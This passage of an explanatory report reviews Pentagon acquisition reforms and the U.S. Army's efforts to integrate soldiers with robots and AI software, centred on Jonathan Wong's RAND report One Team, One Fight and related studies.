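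This is hard to reconcile with Wong's 2016 advice to keep rapid procedures for wartime, and with the review's warning against forcing every program into one model. The overhaul's new portfolio acquisition executives suit his ideas better. Each will oversee a group of related programs that previously had separate budgets and offices. If they can move money within the group, they could drop failing projects and expand successful ones, as he wanted in 2020. The entrepreneur Steve Blank welcomed these posts but warned that merging broken parts of the system would not repair them. In *Making the wrong things go faster at the Department of War*, Blank (2026) described the danger as "making bad ideas go faster."

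A July 2026 Army policy also lets the new executives make materiel release decisions, which determine whether equipment is ready to issue to troops, according to Edwards (2026) in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*. This could remove a delay, but it also means that officials under pressure to deliver quickly decide when equipment is ready. The MRAP showed how easily upkeep can suffer under that pressure.

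Early assessments of the Pentagon's acquisition reforms are discouraging. According to an annual GAO assessment described by Bennet (2026) in *GAO Report*, immature technologies were still delaying weapons in 2026, and the Pentagon had not fully carried out the reforms. On December 3, 2026, GAO warned in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* that the services' changes to requirements and portfolio management might not meet their goals. Neither finding shows whether the reforms would work if the Pentagon completed them.

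AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) argues that incomplete reform is an old problem at the Pentagon, where incentives favor continuity over experiment. RAND researchers counted 63 separate acquisition reform initiatives between 1989 and 2002. Wong and his co-authors asked the department to let each reform run for several years and measure the results before starting another. The Adaptive Acquisition Framework had been in place for less than six years when Hegseth announced the next overhaul.

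## Integrating soldiers with AI-enabled machines

After the military buys a machine, troops have to learn to fight alongside it. Wong addressed that problem in *One Team, One Fight: Volume I*, his 71-page RAND report of July 2025. The report covers human-machine integration, which means combining soldiers with robots or AI software in one unit or staff to carry out military tasks.

### Robots in a unit and software on a staff

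The U.S. Army often uses the term "human-machine integration" for robots alone. Its *Human-Machine Integration* describes formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. In March 2024, for example, soldiers from an infantry battalion used a robotic dog in an Army experiment.

Broader definitions can include software. An article in the Army's Protection Professional Bulletin defines integration as joining humans and machines into "one cohesive system or unit." The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) uses the term "human-machine teaming" and covers both uncrewed vehicles and software that helps people interpret information and make decisions.

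*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in 2025 an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base had the task of building courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. When a robot fails, the failure is usually obvious, because it gets stuck or loses its signal, but a flawed plan can look convincing until someone acts on it. Staff officers therefore need to know when to doubt the software.

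### The comparison with close-knit teams

Wong and his co-authors consider both small units and staffs. In the best small units, according to the report's abstract, a soldier can instantly recognize a comrade in the dark by silhouette and gait. The best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style and needs. Soldiers build this familiarity by working together, and the Army cannot buy it with the equipment.

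According to the abstract, AI has become relevant to the military, as shown by machines that drive themselves through complex city traffic and the "startlingly humanlike" output of large language models. But success in civilian life does not guarantee a smooth introduction in the military. The Army can borrow from civilian experience but will have to adapt it substantially.

Wong and colleagues investigated the difficulties that could arise when the Army pairs soldiers with AI for specific tasks, and recommended ways to overcome them so that the Army builds systems that work well with their users. RAND's public summary does not list the obstacles or recommendations.

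The comparison with close-knit teams suggests that a successful demonstration can mislead. A robot may perform well with operators who have practiced with it for months and still be a burden to a platoon that received it last week. The comparison fits some machines better than others, though. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes warfare with large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose. Soldiers won't get to know one of those drones as they would a comrade, and they don't need to if every drone of that model behaves the same way. They need the model to stay predictable, and a software update could suddenly change its behavior.

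The title implies a second volume, but RAND does not appear to have released one. RAND's list of publications by Emily Lathrop, one of Wong's co-authors on the report, includes several titles from 2026 but only the first volume of *One Team, One Fight*. A second volume could still be in preparation, be restricted to official readers or have different authors.

### The Army's plans

The Army began its effort to build human-machine formations in 2023. Christine Wormuth, then secretary of the Army, wanted "no blood for first contact," meaning that robots should meet the enemy before soldiers did, according to *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025). General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, gave the example that troops on an assault bridge during a river crossing should not be the ones who discover where the enemy is. He wanted people to make the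 ethical decisions in combat and said, "We're never going to offload that on a robot," according to C4ISRNET's *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023).

Dooley and Miles add that the Army eventually wants one soldier to control many robots. This may be hard to combine with the familiarity Wong's team describes, because each additional machine leaves the soldier less attention for the others and for the rest of the unit.

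An Army technology office planned to field the first human-machine platoon in fiscal 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The plan covered ground and air robots, in versions for armored and infantry units. It is unclear whether the Army still expects to field the platoon in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

The Army has meanwhile reorganized around autonomous systems more generally. On October 1, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single office to buy the Army's priority autonomous systems, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The Army's acting chief of staff said the Army had formed the command by redesignating its existing Futures and Concepts Command, Sampson (2026) reported in *LaNeve to industry*.

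The buying office could make it easier to tailor acquisition to autonomous systems, but the difficulties Wong's team studied continue after delivery. Two other announcements that month address those difficulties more directly. The Army is creating a job for robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems in operations (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). Officials also want to train soldiers in the "new basics" of unmanned systems (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say*).

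The Army is also setting up formations to test autonomous warfare. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, pointed to Coco's delivery robots and said that "surely your Army can figure this out," according to Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026). Wong and his co-authors treat this kind of civilian parallel with caution. A delivery robot does not have to keep up with an infantry platoon or work while an enemy jams its signals.

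### Obstacles in other studies

An independent study from the Carnegie Endowment places more of the difficulty inside the Pentagon and its suppliers. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight barriers:

- technical problems
- cultural inertia
- bureaucratic processes
- political obstacles
- industrial challenges
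- testing and evaluation requirements
- integration complexities
- oversight constraints

Most of these problems can stop or delay a system before a soldier uses it, whereas the abstract of *One Team, One Fight* focuses on the interaction between soldier and machine. The two explanations are compatible, and the problems can make each other worse. For example, if slow purchasing leaves a unit with only a few robots, its soldiers get little practice with them.

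Steckler also found that most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but did not bring strategic success. Drones have become more autonomous but still need significant involvement from their pilots, so the Army's vision of one soldier controlling many robots remains some way off.

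*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Air Force, offers more specific advice on staff software. It recommends giving priority to AI tools that fit the way analysts already work and reduce the need for training support, and planning for the loss of skills as analysts come to rely on AI. These recommendations can conflict, since a tool that needs little training may also give analysts little practice at doing the work themselves, which would make it harder for them to catch the tool's mistakes. Because the study also comes from RAND, it is not an independent check on Wong's work.

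The Army has been looking for ways to measure soldiers' trust in human-machine formations, which its researchers have studied since 2023, according to Mezzacappa's *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (2025). High trust alone would not show that integration has worked, because soldiers can also trust an unreliable machine. A better test would compare their trust with how often the machine is right.

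### Wong's views on the risks of AI

The abstract of *One Team, One Fight* describes practical risks, namely that the Army might adopt AI systems that work poorly with its soldiers. It takes no position on AI catastrophe or on whether weapons should select their own targets. Lathrop's publications include a 2025 RAND report on the risk of human extinction from AI, but that is not evidence of Wong's views. Another RAND researcher, Yuna Huh Wong, led the 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which readers could easily attribute to Jonathan Wong because of the shared surname.
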